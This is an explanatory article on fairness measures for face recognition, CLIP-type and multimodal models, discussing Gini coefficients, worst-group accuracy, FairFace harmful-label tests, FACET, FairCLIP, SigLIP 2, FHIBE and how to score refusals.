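If four groups have false match rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%, the Gini coefficient is 1.2 / (2 × 4 × 0.6), or 0.25. Equal rates would give 0. Doubling every rate doubles the differences but leaves the Gini unchanged.

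The table shows results on RFW, which has 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people in each of four ethnic groups. The last two columns use the threshold for the overall equal error rate.

| Model | Equal error rate | Largest difference in false match rate (points) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 29.46% | 47.8 | 0.293 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.39% | 16.8 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.98% | 40.6 | 0.205 |
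| Idefics3-8B | 35.08% | 39.9 | 0.181 |
| Valley2 | 39.67% | 5.7 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.14% | 27.0 | 0.131 |
| Ovis1.5 | 49.18% | 7.3 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.35% | 24.0 | 0.080 |

FaceLLM-8B, the only model trained specifically on faces, was the most accurate and had the highest Gini. Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini, and its accuracy was close to chance. Across the eight models, higher accuracy tended to go with higher inequality, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

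FaceLLM was more accurate than Ovis1.5 for every ethnic group. When each group had its own threshold, FaceLLM's equal error rates ranged from 21% to 35%, and Ovis1.5's from 45% to 53%. At the shared threshold, the published differences and ratios imply that FaceLLM wrongly accepted about 13% of the different-person pairs in one group and 60% in another, while Ovis1.5 wrongly accepted roughly 70% to 85% in every group. Ovis1.5's false-accept and false-reject rates therefore can't have been equal at that threshold, probably because it gave too few distinct scores. FaceLLM's gap is still a serious problem, because a shared threshold would expose some groups to far more false matches than others.

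Valley2 had a smaller gap than Ovis1.5 but a much higher Gini. Its false match rates averaged only about 10%, so a gap of 5.7 points was large in relative terms. Poor accuracy doesn't guarantee a small gap. Qwen2-VL-2B couldn't distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs, but its false match rates differed by 24 points between groups, far more than random guessing would produce with 3,000 pairs per group. Its answers must have depended on something in the pictures that varied between groups.

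The second dataset, IJB-C, often has many pictures of each person, and the researchers averaged the scores over all pairs of pictures. FaceLLM's equal error rate fell to 5.13%, the lowest of the eight models. It also had the smallest gender gap, with a difference of 0.1 points in false match rates and a Gini of 0.004. A model can therefore have both high accuracy and a small gap.

For ethnicity on IJB-C, the choice of measure changed the ranking. FaceLLM had the smallest difference, 2.0 points, compared with 10.3 for Qwen2-VL-2B. But Qwen2-VL-2B had the lower Gini (0.059 against 0.092) because its differences were small relative to its equal error rate of 33.69%.

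The Gini's maximum also depends on the number of groups. It is 0.75 with four groups and 0.5 with two, so the ethnicity and gender values aren't on the same scale. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure to face recognition in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They multiply it by n / (n − 1) for n groups, which makes the maximum 1 in both cases. Öztürk and colleagues omit this factor and conclude that gender gaps are smaller than ethnicity gaps. At the equal-error threshold on IJB-C, their Gini is lower for gender in six of the eight models, but in only four with the correction.

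The Gini is also unreliable when errors are rare. At a threshold that allows 0.1% false matches, several models reached the maximum of 0.75 for ethnicity or 0.5 for gender. The test had between 670 and 5,000 comparisons within each ethnic group, so a rate of 0.1% means at most five false matches. One or two errors in a single group can produce the maximum.

### The chance level of the worst group

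Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups, exposes models that work badly for everyone. It needs its own chance level, which depends on how the tester defines the groups.

If each group contains images of only one class, such as blonde men, a guesser that ignores the images has the same expected accuracy on a group as on that group's class. On a two-way task, its expected accuracy on the worst group is therefore at most 50%, which it can reach by flipping a fair coin. Always giving the same answer gets zero accuracy on the worst group. If the groups mix both classes, a constant answer can do much better. For example, if 80% of the images in every group show cats, always answering "cat" gets a worst-group accuracy of 80%.

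Noise further lowers the measured score of the worst group. If a classifier guesses by coin flip and is tested on 100 images per group, each group's accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. With eight groups, the lowest score is on average 1.42 standard errors below 50%, or about 43%. The average lowest score is 47% with two groups and about 40% with 32.

A worst-group accuracy just below 50% can be evidence of skill. With eight groups of 100 images each, a classifier that guesses by coin flip gets at least 49 images right in every group only about 2% of the time.

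### A study of 194 vision-language models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, all zero-shot. They measured worst-group accuracy on a hair-colour test using CelebA, with four groups, and a car test, UrbanCars, with eight, and compared it with top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. In UrbanCars, a model decides whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each match the type of car or conflict with it.

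The table gives rank correlations across the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet and, to a lesser extent, on the worst CelebA group, but size had almost no correlation with accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. The UrbanCars result depends partly on how the labels are worded. When the researchers repeated the test with the 80 ImageNet templates, the correlation rose to 0.19.

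They also compared models that differed only in the size of the image network. Accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group was on average 4.2 points lower with the larger network, but it rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons and fell in 13. Many comparisons shared a model, and in one series of increasingly large networks, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4%. This is weak evidence that larger networks lower accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect them to improve it.

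ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to individual models. Three models with similar scores differed by up to 55 points in their worst UrbanCars group:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (gopt, 384 pixels) | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP (SO400M, 384 pixels) | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| CLIP (bigG "worldwide", 378 pixels) | 83.0% | 31.2% |

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the UrbanCars test set has 1,000 images. If the groups are equal in size, each has 125 images, and the worst-group accuracy of 31.2% is 39 correct answers out of 125. With groups of that size, a classifier that guessed by coin flip would average about 44% on its worst group, and its worst group would score 31.2% or lower in fewer than one in 5,000 trials.

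A score this far below 50% means the model systematically gave the wrong answer in that group. The background and nearby object may have misled it. For example, it may have called a pickup truck an urban car because the truck was on a city street next to a traffic light. Or it may have favoured one answer regardless of the surroundings. The accuracies of all eight groups would help separate these explanations. A general preference for "urban" would lower accuracy in all four groups of country cars, while misleading surroundings would mainly lower it where they conflict with the car.

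There is good evidence that misleading surroundings alone can push accuracy below chance. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars images in which the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time. Accuracy was 98.5% on images with the same mix as in training. It was 8 points lower when only the background conflicted with the car, 10 points lower when only the object did, and 61 points lower when both did. Accuracy on the worst group was 20.0%. The zero-shot models weren't trained on these images, but they may have learned similar associations from the internet.

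A lower worst-group score doesn't always mean a less capable model. Models trained on YFCC-15M, a relatively small dataset, averaged 33.5% on ImageNet and 47.4% in their worst UrbanCars group, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The CLIP model with 83.0% on ImageNet scored lower than they did in its worst UrbanCars group. Neither result is good enough for a user who needs reliable answers in every group.

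### Choosing a measure

The difference in accuracy between groups is the easiest measure to explain, and it shows how many more errors one group will experience. It works well when all the models are well above chance and have similar accuracy. On its own, it can mislead when used to compare a weak model with a strong one.

The ratio of error rates is more informative when accuracy is high. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy makes twice as many errors as one with 95%. Near chance, large differences in skill barely change this ratio. The ratio of skill above chance is more informative there, but it is also very noisy. If chance is 50% and a classifier is right on 55% of 1,000 images, its skill above chance is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 8. If its skill on another group of images is 10 points, the ratio could be from about 1.2 to 5, even before counting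 the noise in that group.

Worst-group accuracy is the best of the four measures for deciding whether a model is good enough for everyone. It doesn't show how much better the model does on the other groups, and it can depend on a small group or one whose images are hard for any model. A results table can avoid most of these problems by listing the accuracy and number of images for each group, together with the chance level. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

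When testing a model for biased answers, it also helps to check whether the model can recognise the attribute in question. *Melange* (2026) asked multimodal models to identify attributes such as the gender or age of people in generated pictures, choosing between two options, so chance was 50%. The models were right 90% to 95% of the time. Counting only the items on which they had recognised the attribute changed their fairness scores by about 0.01 at most, so high fairness scores weren't simply a result of failing to recognise the attribute.

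### Closing a gap by lowering the better score

A developer can also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Philosophers call this levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues tested fairness methods on CelebA and found that nearly all lowered accuracy for both men and women, even as the usual gap measures improved. Only the researchers' own method, which generates additional training images, raised accuracy in the worse-served group.

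One explanation for why a small gap can mean a weak model is that modern image networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. The gap on those images is then close to zero, so a method that tries to equalise errors during training has little to correct. The gap that matters appears on new images, and anything that makes the model worse in general can shrink it.

Some methods lower accuracy more than others. In the wavy-hair test by Tan and colleagues, MCDP raised the equalised-odds score from 81.9 to 89.6 but lowered accuracy by about 6 points for both men and women. GapReg, which also penalises differences between groups during training, reached a score of 93.9 and lowered overall accuracy by only about 1 point.

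Tan and colleagues therefore propose a rule of "fairness without harm", under which a model may not do worse for any group than a well-tuned ordinary model does. RandAugment, a form of data augmentation, met this standard on the test sets of all seven datasets they used, but it slightly widened the gap on five of them. Someone who chose models only by the size of the gap would have rejected it on those five, although no group did worse with it.

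*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives an example from cancer screening, in which a system misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers can improve recall for Black patients by classifying more of their uncertain cases as high risk, though this causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by classifying some uncertain cases among white patients as low risk. This second step makes recall equal, but the system then misses more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

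Methods that enforce equal recall while keeping accuracy as high as possible tend to raise recall in the group where it is lower and reduce it in the other. Changing the lowest-confidence predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. Closing the gap only by raising the lower recall would require changing predictions with higher confidence.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum rate instead, for example a recall of at least 90% in every group. Lowering recall in the better-served group doesn't help meet such a target. They still see gaps as a useful warning that a system may be harming some people more than others.

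Their objection applies when one group can gain without the other losing. If a clinic can scan only 100 patients, giving more places to one group leaves fewer for the other. Lower recall in the better-served group may then be necessary to find more cancers in the worse-served one, and the clinic may be unable to meet a minimum rate for each group without more scans.

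## Tests of CLIP and its successors by class and group

Accuracy figures for each group reflect only the labels offered in the test. In 2021, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP recognised gender well in every race category of FairFace. When they added insulting labels to the options, the model assigned one of them to almost a fifth of the faces. Researchers have since tested many CLIP-type models in similar ways, often on the same photographs.

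### Gender accuracy and harmful labels

In the gender test, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy across the 14 combinations of race and gender ranged from 95.3% for White women to 98.3% for Indian women and Middle Eastern men.

The second test used 10,000 FairFace photographs and 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race category with "man" or "woman". The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the results of both tests in percent. The last column is the sum of the two before it, which don't overlap because each face gets only one label.

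| FairFace category | Gender correct | Non-human label | Crime-related label | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.7 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 95.9 | 5.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 98.0 | 7.6 | 24.4 | 32.0 |
| Latino | 97.5 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 98.0 | 2.0 | 19.7 | 21.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 96.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 96.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

None of the seven added labels is right for any face, so the ideal rate of choosing them is zero. Uniform random guessing would pick a non-human label 19% of the time and a crime-related one 14% of the time, with the same rates for every group. CLIP's rates differed between groups. It gave non-human labels to 14.4% of Black faces and 7.6% of Indian faces. If the race categories were equal in size, each had about 1,430 faces, and this difference is nearly six standard errors.

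CLIP gave harmful labels to Black and White faces about equally often, but it gave more non-human labels to Black faces and more crime-related labels to White ones. Reporting only the combined rate, as in the last column, would omit the most serious finding, because comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

The gender test couldn't have revealed these errors, because gender accuracy depends only on which of two similarities is larger, not on how either compares with the similarity for a label outside the test. Suppose that a photograph of a woman has a similarity of 0.24 with "woman", 0.21 with "man" and 0.25 with "animal". If the list contains only the first two labels, CLIP's prediction is "woman", which counts as correct. If "animal" is added, the prediction becomes "animal".

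### How the label set changes the result

Radford and colleagues noticed that people under 20 received the harmful labels most often, so they repeated the test with one more label, "child". The table shows the percentage of faces in each age group that received a non-human or crime-related label.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
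| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

The original list had labels for men and women but none that fitted a child well. Adding a label to a CLIP-type model can only move images from the existing labels to the new one, and adding "child" removed 88% of the harmful answers for ages 3 to 9. It made little difference for people over 20, because the label rarely fits them.

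The model was the same in both tests. If it placed a boy's photograph closer to "thief" than to any of the labels for men and women, it still did so after "child" was added, and a developer who left out "child" would get the old result. The lack of a fitting label explains much of the difference between age groups. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between races, because every race category had two labels of its own. But Radford and colleagues give no breakdown by race with "child" on the list, so it is unclear how many of the non-human labels for Black faces went to children.

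By editing the list of candidate labels, a tester can raise or lower the rate of harmful labels without changing the model, and can bring it to zero by deleting the harmful ones. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the full list. For a particular product, the sensible list is the one its users will have, including any label that could insult someone. A general-purpose model has no such list, since any developer can write a new one. It helps to run the test with several lists, including at least one with a fitting, neutral label for everyone.

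Some applications return every label above a minimum probability instead of only the most probable one, so the choice of minimum also affects the results. Radford and colleagues tested this on photographs of members of the US Congress, using a list of 300 occupations. At a minimum of 4%, the most probable labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. CLIP's probabilities add up to 100% over the whole list, so the average for 300 labels is 0.33%. A minimum of 0.5% therefore includes labels with probabilities only slightly above average. These labels are still evidence of an association, but a minimum that low would rarely make sense in a product.

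The researchers also tried a list of all the labels that the image services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for these photographs. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. When the researchers lowered the cut-off from 4% to 0.5%, the labels most typical of men changed to clothing, such as "suit" and "necktie". CLIP recognised gender with 100% accuracy on the same photographs.

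### FACET

In the FairFace gender test, gender is the class CLIP predicts. FACET, a test set from Meta, uses gender only to group people. The model predicts whether a person is, for example, a nurse or a guitarist, and the tester compares its accuracy across groups that differ in appearance.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 31,702 images showing 49,551 annotated people in 52 classes. The researchers began with every category of person in WordNet, a database of concepts, and removed offensive categories, which left 1,239. From these they kept mainly jobs, sports and pastimes that are also classes in the larger version of ImageNet. The photographs come from the dataset behind Meta's Segment Anything model. The researchers found candidate images by searching captions and tags rather than using a classifier, because a biased classifier would have skewed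 the selection.

Trained annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan then worked in stages:

1. They discarded images without anyone from the target classes, or with more than five such people. This removed about 80% of the candidates.
2. They drew a box around each person who belonged to a class and named the class, with a second one if needed. Someone in scrubs could be both a doctor and a nurse.
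3. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone on the ten-point Monk scale. Each chose at least two neighbouring values, because lighting makes a single value unreliable.
4. They recorded perceived gender presentation, perceived age group, hair, accessories, lighting and how much of the person was visible.

Annotators could answer "cannot be determined" for any attribute. They perceived 67% of the people as having more stereotypically male attributes and 21% as having more stereotypically female ones. Below, "men" and "women" refer to these two groups. Only 95 people fell outside both categories, too few to measure accuracy for them in any class.

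Gustafson and colleagues tested a zero-shot CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on the roughly 21,000 images with a single annotated person. They calculated recall for each class and group, and compared two groups only if each had at least 50 images. The table shows some of the largest gender gaps, together with the number of people of each gender in the whole dataset.

| Class | Recall gap (points) | Higher for | Men | Women | Standard error (points) |
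|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 16.4 | men | 266 | 173 | 4.9 |
| Craftsman | 13.6 | men | 785 | 220 | 3.8 |
| Laborer | 10.3 | men | 2,208 | 378 | 2.8 |
| Guitarist | 4.0 | men | 1,115 | 87 | 5.6 |
| Dancer | 21.7 | women | 510 | 812 | 2.8 |
| Retailer | 17.0 | women | 296 | 234 | 4.4 |
| Reporter | 16.0 | women | 302 | 145 | 5.1 |
| Nurse | 12.9 | women | 322 | 535 | 3.5 |
| Hairdresser | 5.2 | women | 342 | 85 | 6.1 |

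The standard errors are rough estimates from these counts, assuming a recall of about 50%. They are too small, because the test left out everyone who shared a picture with another annotated person. If about 42% of the people in each class were alone in their picture, as in the dataset overall, the standard errors would be about 1.5 times as large.

Even then, the gap for dancers is about five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. The gap for gardeners shrinks to about two standard errors, and because it is the largest gap in favour of men out of dozens of classes, it is probably partly luck. The gaps for guitarists and hairdressers are smaller than one standard error. The result for hairdressers includes only 85 women, too few to support the stereotype that Gustafson and colleagues see in it.

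A real gap in recall between women and men can have several causes. The examples shown to annotators for "dancer" included a ballerina and a break-dancer. If a larger share of the women than of the men were ballet dancers, and CLIP recognised ballet dancers more reliably, women would have the higher recall even if gender had no effect on CLIP's predictions. Comparing women and men within each type of dance would test this.

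CLIP identifies a larger share of female retailers than male retailers partly because it applies the label "retailer" more readily to women in general. It wrongly labeled women as retailers more often than it did men, by 3.8 percentage points. If a fifth of the 21,000 test images show women, that is about 160 extra errors, compared with 234 female retailers in the dataset.

Recall differed more by age than by gender. CLIP recognised 57.5% of sellers who looked younger than 25, 72.8% of those who looked between 25 and 65, and 86.2% of those who looked older. For guitarists, recall was highest in the middle group, so CLIP did not consistently recognise older people best.

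### Opposite gaps cancel in an average

Averaging such gaps over classes can make them disappear. Recall is 16.4 points higher for men among gardeners and 16.0 points higher for women among reporters. Counting gaps in favour of men as positive, the average is:

(16.4 − 16.0) / 2 = 0.2 points

The typical size of the two gaps is 16.2 points. Gustafson and colleagues list the ten largest gaps in each direction. Those in favour of men add up to 78.6 points and those in favour of women to 109.8, so over the 20 classes:

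average gap = (78.6 − 109.8) / 20 = −1.6 points

average size of the gaps = (78.6 + 109.8) / 20 = 9.4 points

The second figure shows that recall differs by a lot in many classes, while the first figure alone suggests only that CLIP works slightly better for women. This is why Gustafson and colleagues report results by class.

An aggregate score can also hide bias in image search. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, criticise an earlier study of CLIP for adding up signed bias scores across all its search queries, which lets opposite biases cancel. If "home-maker" returns mostly women and "technician" mostly men, the total looks balanced although each search is skewed.

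Averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, but noise then inflates the average because sizes can't be negative. If recall were truly equal in every class and each gap had a standard error of 7 points, the average size would still be about 5.6 points. An average of 9.4 points over the 20 largest gaps is therefore weaker evidence of real differences than it seems. A reader needs both the signed and absolute averages, and an estimate of the average size that noise alone would produce.

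### Debiasing methods scored on FACET

FACET has become a common test for methods that try to remove bias from CLIP. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, propose a method that does not require retraining CLIP. They train a simple classifier to predict gender from CLIP's image vectors, remove the direction the classifier relies on, and repeat both steps on the resulting vectors. They then add the same neutral average to every vector. The table compares this method with earlier ones on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

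| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 52.2 | 11.6 |
| DeAR | 50.1 | 10.4 |
| CLIP-clip | 51.6 | 10.8 |
| Prompt-Debias | 52.0 | 10.6 |
| SFID | 52.1 | 10.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 51.3 | 9.9 |

The improvement is small. Each gap has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points when the researchers resample the test images, so the ranking of the last two methods is weak evidence that one is better than the other. SFID also lost less accuracy.

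It is not entirely clear what the gap measures. Zhao and colleagues define it as follows:

gap = average over classes of |share of one group's images given the label − share of the other group's images given the label|

Each group's shares add up to 100% over the 52 classes, so the differences can total at most 200 points, and their average can't exceed 3.8. The published values are about three times that. They are most likely differences in recall within each class, which fits the paper's description of bias as a difference in accuracy between groups in the same class. If so, part of the 11.6 points is noise, which no debiasing method can remove.

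The formula as written is a form of demographic parity, so even a perfect classifier would fail it on FACET, where women make up most of the dancers and few of the guitarists.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict gender from the vectors of FairFace photographs. Their method reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 67.7%, whereas SFID left it at 94.0%. Yet the two methods had nearly the same gap on FACET, so making gender harder for a simple classifier to predict is evidently not enough to equalise recall. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the pictures show, which would remain even if the vectors contained no information about gender.

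Papers from 2026 are hard to compare with these figures because they use FACET differently. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) keeps all 52 classes and groups people by perceived gender. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) drops ten "prediction-sink" classes, such as "student", "speaker" and "computer user", from both the images and the answer list. On the remaining 42, a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) reached 64.3%. The network and the label set both changed, so the 12-point rise over ViT-B/32 can't be attributed to either change alone.

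Removing labels that models often choose wrongly makes the rest easier to study, but it also leaves out some of the original findings. Five of the ten dropped classes (student, speaker, prayer, climber and skateboarder) are among the 20 with the largest gender gaps in the original test. The 2026 study still found gender bias in many of the remaining classes, but age bias in only a few.

### The FairCLIP reproduction

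FairCLIP, a method from 2024, retrains CLIP to treat groups more alike. It adds a penalty when the similarity scores between images and their texts are distributed differently for one group than for everyone. Its developers reported that this made CLIP fairer and more accurate at detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, from scans.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not confirm this. The original code differed from the published formulas, and it appeared to choose the best version of the model on the test set, which tends to inflate the score. They corrected the second problem and ran each experiment three times. In the comparison by race, ordinary retraining gave an area under the ROC curve of 70.1%, where 50% is chance, and FairCLIP gave 66.3%. FairCLIP also scored lower within each group (Asian, Black and White patients), and its difference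 in equalised odds was slightly larger. Results varied so much between runs that this increase could be noise.

The penalty brought the groups' distributions of similarity scores much closer together, in some cases reducing the distance between them by more than 99%, but this didn't make diagnoses more equal. Matching the similarity scores of two groups doesn't ensure that the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones in both.

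Bakker and colleagues also tested gender recognition on 10,954 FairFace photographs with CLIP's smallest network, which had undergone ordinary retraining on 11,000 others. The area under the ROC curve was 95.0% for Black faces and 97.7% to 99.3% for the other race categories. The differences between age groups were larger. The score was 88.5% at ages 0 to 2, 91.5% at 3 to 9 and 94.2% at 10 to 19, compared with over 99% for every group between 20 and 59.

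In the 2021 test, accuracy on Black faces was close to the average. Bakker and colleagues used a small, retrained network and a different measure, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a gap found in one version of CLIP may not exist in another. The low score for babies probably reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the model's ability, because a baby's face often gives few clues to its gender, and the labels come from crowd workers who saw only the photograph.

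FairCLIP hardly changed these figures. The score for Black faces rose from 95.0% to 95.3%, and the score for ages 0 to 2 fell from 88.5% to 88.1%.

The test also shows that error rates can differ between groups even when every group scores highly. The difference in equalised odds between races was about 14 points, although no race category scored below 95%. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the model ranks faces within one group. If all of a group's scores shift upwards, the ranking within the group stays the same, but a cut-off shared by all groups will produce more false positives in that group.

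### SigLIP 2 and the choice of fairness measure

Google's SigLIP 2 is one of the strongest successors to CLIP. Its paper, *SigLIP 2* (2025), compares it with the first SigLIP on photographs from many countries and on two measures of fairness. Some of the photographs come from Dollar Street, the collection of household objects, and GeoDE, a similar collection. *No Filter* (2024) used both to test whether training on lightly filtered data from around the world gives a model broader cultural knowledge.

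At an image size of 512 pixels, zero-shot accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.9% on Dollar Street and from 94.1% to 94.2% on GeoDE. These are averages over all the photographs, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for the households whose photographs earlier models classified least accurately.

The first fairness measure, the largest difference in accuracy between income levels on Dollar Street, does address this. The second, called representation bias, measures how strongly the model associates pictures of objects, such as cars, with one gender. Lower values are better for both measures.

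| Model (256 pixels) | Income gap (points) | Representation bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B/16 | 30.2 | 35.6 |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 29.7 | 19.4 |
| SigLIP L/16 | 32.0 | 35.5 |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 31.1 | 7.3 |

Representation bias fell by almost half in the smaller model and by four fifths in the larger one, but the income gap barely changed. Google had adjusted the training data to weaken the kind of associations that the representation bias measure detects, so the improvement shows that the adjustment worked. It is little evidence about any other gap. SigLIP 2 is less biased in its gender associations, but calling it "less biased" without that qualification would be misleading about income.

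SigLIP 2 is also more accurate than its predecessor on most of these tests, so its lower representation bias doesn't indicate a weaker model.

### FHIBE

FairFace and FACET rely on strangers' judgments of photographs, whereas the people pictured in FHIBE agreed to take part and described themselves. Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published the dataset in *Nature* in November 2025. They compared it with 27 earlier datasets and, according to Nature Asia, found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, the company created the dataset in part because developers who had no responsibly collected test set sometimes decided not to check for bias at all.

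FHIBE also records more about how each picture was taken. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists variation in the people, the camera and the surroundings, including lighting and distance. A tester who finds lower accuracy for darker skin can check whether those pictures were also darker or taken from further away. The self-reported pronouns also helped reveal CLIP's errors on men with long hair.

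FACET is still the better choice for measuring whether CLIP recognises female gardeners as often as male ones. It has labels for 52 occupations and activities and about 25 times as many people as FHIBE, which was built for tasks such as finding faces and estimating poses. FHIBE is better for studying how people's own identity, their appearance and the conditions of the photograph each affect the result.

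### Objections to classifying people by gender or race

Radford and colleagues warned against relying on their own accuracy figures because benchmark accuracy is only one approximation of fairness and often fails in real use. A model with higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups can still harm some groups more than others. For example, a company could cite good results on under-represented groups to justify face recognition, then use it in ways that affect those groups most.

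Others object to inferring gender or race from images, however accurate the model. Gustafson and colleagues argue that nobody can determine a person's gender from a picture alone, and that systems that try can harm the people they misgender. They left race out of FACET because they don't consider it a visually salient category. They also cite evidence that labelling race can worsen bias and that being assigned the wrong race causes distress.

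FairFace's categories are a further problem. The dataset has two genders and seven races, and Radford and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out large groups entirely. They used the categories to allow comparison with earlier work, and say they do not endorse them. Some of the categories are also hard to tell apart by sight. Every model tested in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) had trouble with the Latino and Southeast Asian labels, which may reflect the categories as much as the models.

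The best argument for using such labels anyway is that nobody can measure a gap between groups without them. Without race labels, the CLIP test would have shown only that 4.9% of all faces were given non-human labels, not that the rate was higher for Black faces. Annotating a test set also differs from selling a product that guesses strangers' gender, because the annotations can stay within the test, record only how someone appears, and allow the answer "cannot be determined".

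The objections are therefore stronger against tests in which gender or race is the class than against those in which it only defines the groups. A model with a perfect score on FACET would recognise nurses and gardeners equally well whatever they look like, which is useful. The FairFace gender test measures how often a model agrees with crowd workers about who looks male. That may help in auditing services that already sell gender classification, as *Gender Shades* did, but a high score doesn't show that anyone should offer such a service.

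Some labels have no correct answer to score against. Ali and colleagues give the example of identifying hard workers from their résumé photographs. They recommend comparing recall between groups when people from different backgrounds would agree on the labels, and comparing how often each group receives a label when they wouldn't. A model could pass the second test by calling the same share of men and women hard-working, but its answers would still be useless to an employer.

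## Tests of multimodal models that answer in words

A model that answers in words may return a label, a sentence that mentions two labels, or a refusal to judge someone from a photograph, whereas CLIP picks from the tester's list. The tester needs a rule for turning that text into a class, and the rule affects the score.

### Turning text into a class

The simplest approach is to ask for a one-word answer. In their February 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues asked the larger models whether the hair was wavy and told them to answer only "Yes" or "No". They had CLIP and BLIP2, which they also used as a matching model, choose between two captions, one for wavy hair and one for non-wavy hair.

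They also let the larger models describe pictures freely, then searched the descriptions for keywords. The gender keywords included "man", "male" and "boy" for one gender and "woman", "female" and "girl" for the other. A search like this has to match whole words, because "woman" contains "man" and "female" contains "male". It also needs a rule for descriptions that mention both, such as "a woman standing next to a man".

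The two formats can give very different results. The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds, in percentage points.

| Model | One word: accuracy | One word: gap | Description: accuracy | Description: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.6% | 28.6 | 95.2% | 2.8 |
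| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 26.4 | 92.6% | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 87.0% | 11.4 | 83.8% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 92.4% | 2.3 | 95.9% | 1.8 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the results from free descriptions closely match the one-word results, but for Llama 3.2 and the small Gemma model, most of the gap disappeared with descriptions. One likely reason is that descriptions often name a species. The keyword list counts "mallard" as a waterbird, so the model doesn't have to classify the bird as one. On race in FairFace, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 32B fell from 64.0% with one-word answers to 42.0% with descriptions.

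A tester can avoid interpreting a model's text by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters A, B and C, as *Melange* does. But users see the generated text, which doesn't always match the most probable letter.

### Scoring refusals

Suppose a model takes a two-way test with 100 images from each of two groups, A and B. It refuses to answer for 10 images in group A and 40 in group B, and it is right on 80% of the rest in each group.

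| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Refused | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy, refusals counted as errors | 72% | 48% |
| Accuracy, refusals left out | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, refusals replaced by coin flips | 77% | 68% |

Counting refusals as errors lowers group B's accuracy to 48% and creates a gap of 24 points between the groups, although the model's answers are equally reliable in both. The model still does better than guessing on group B, even though its accuracy is below 50%, because a coin-flipper that refuses a share r of the images has an expected accuracy of (1 − r) / 2, which is 30% at group B's refusal rate.

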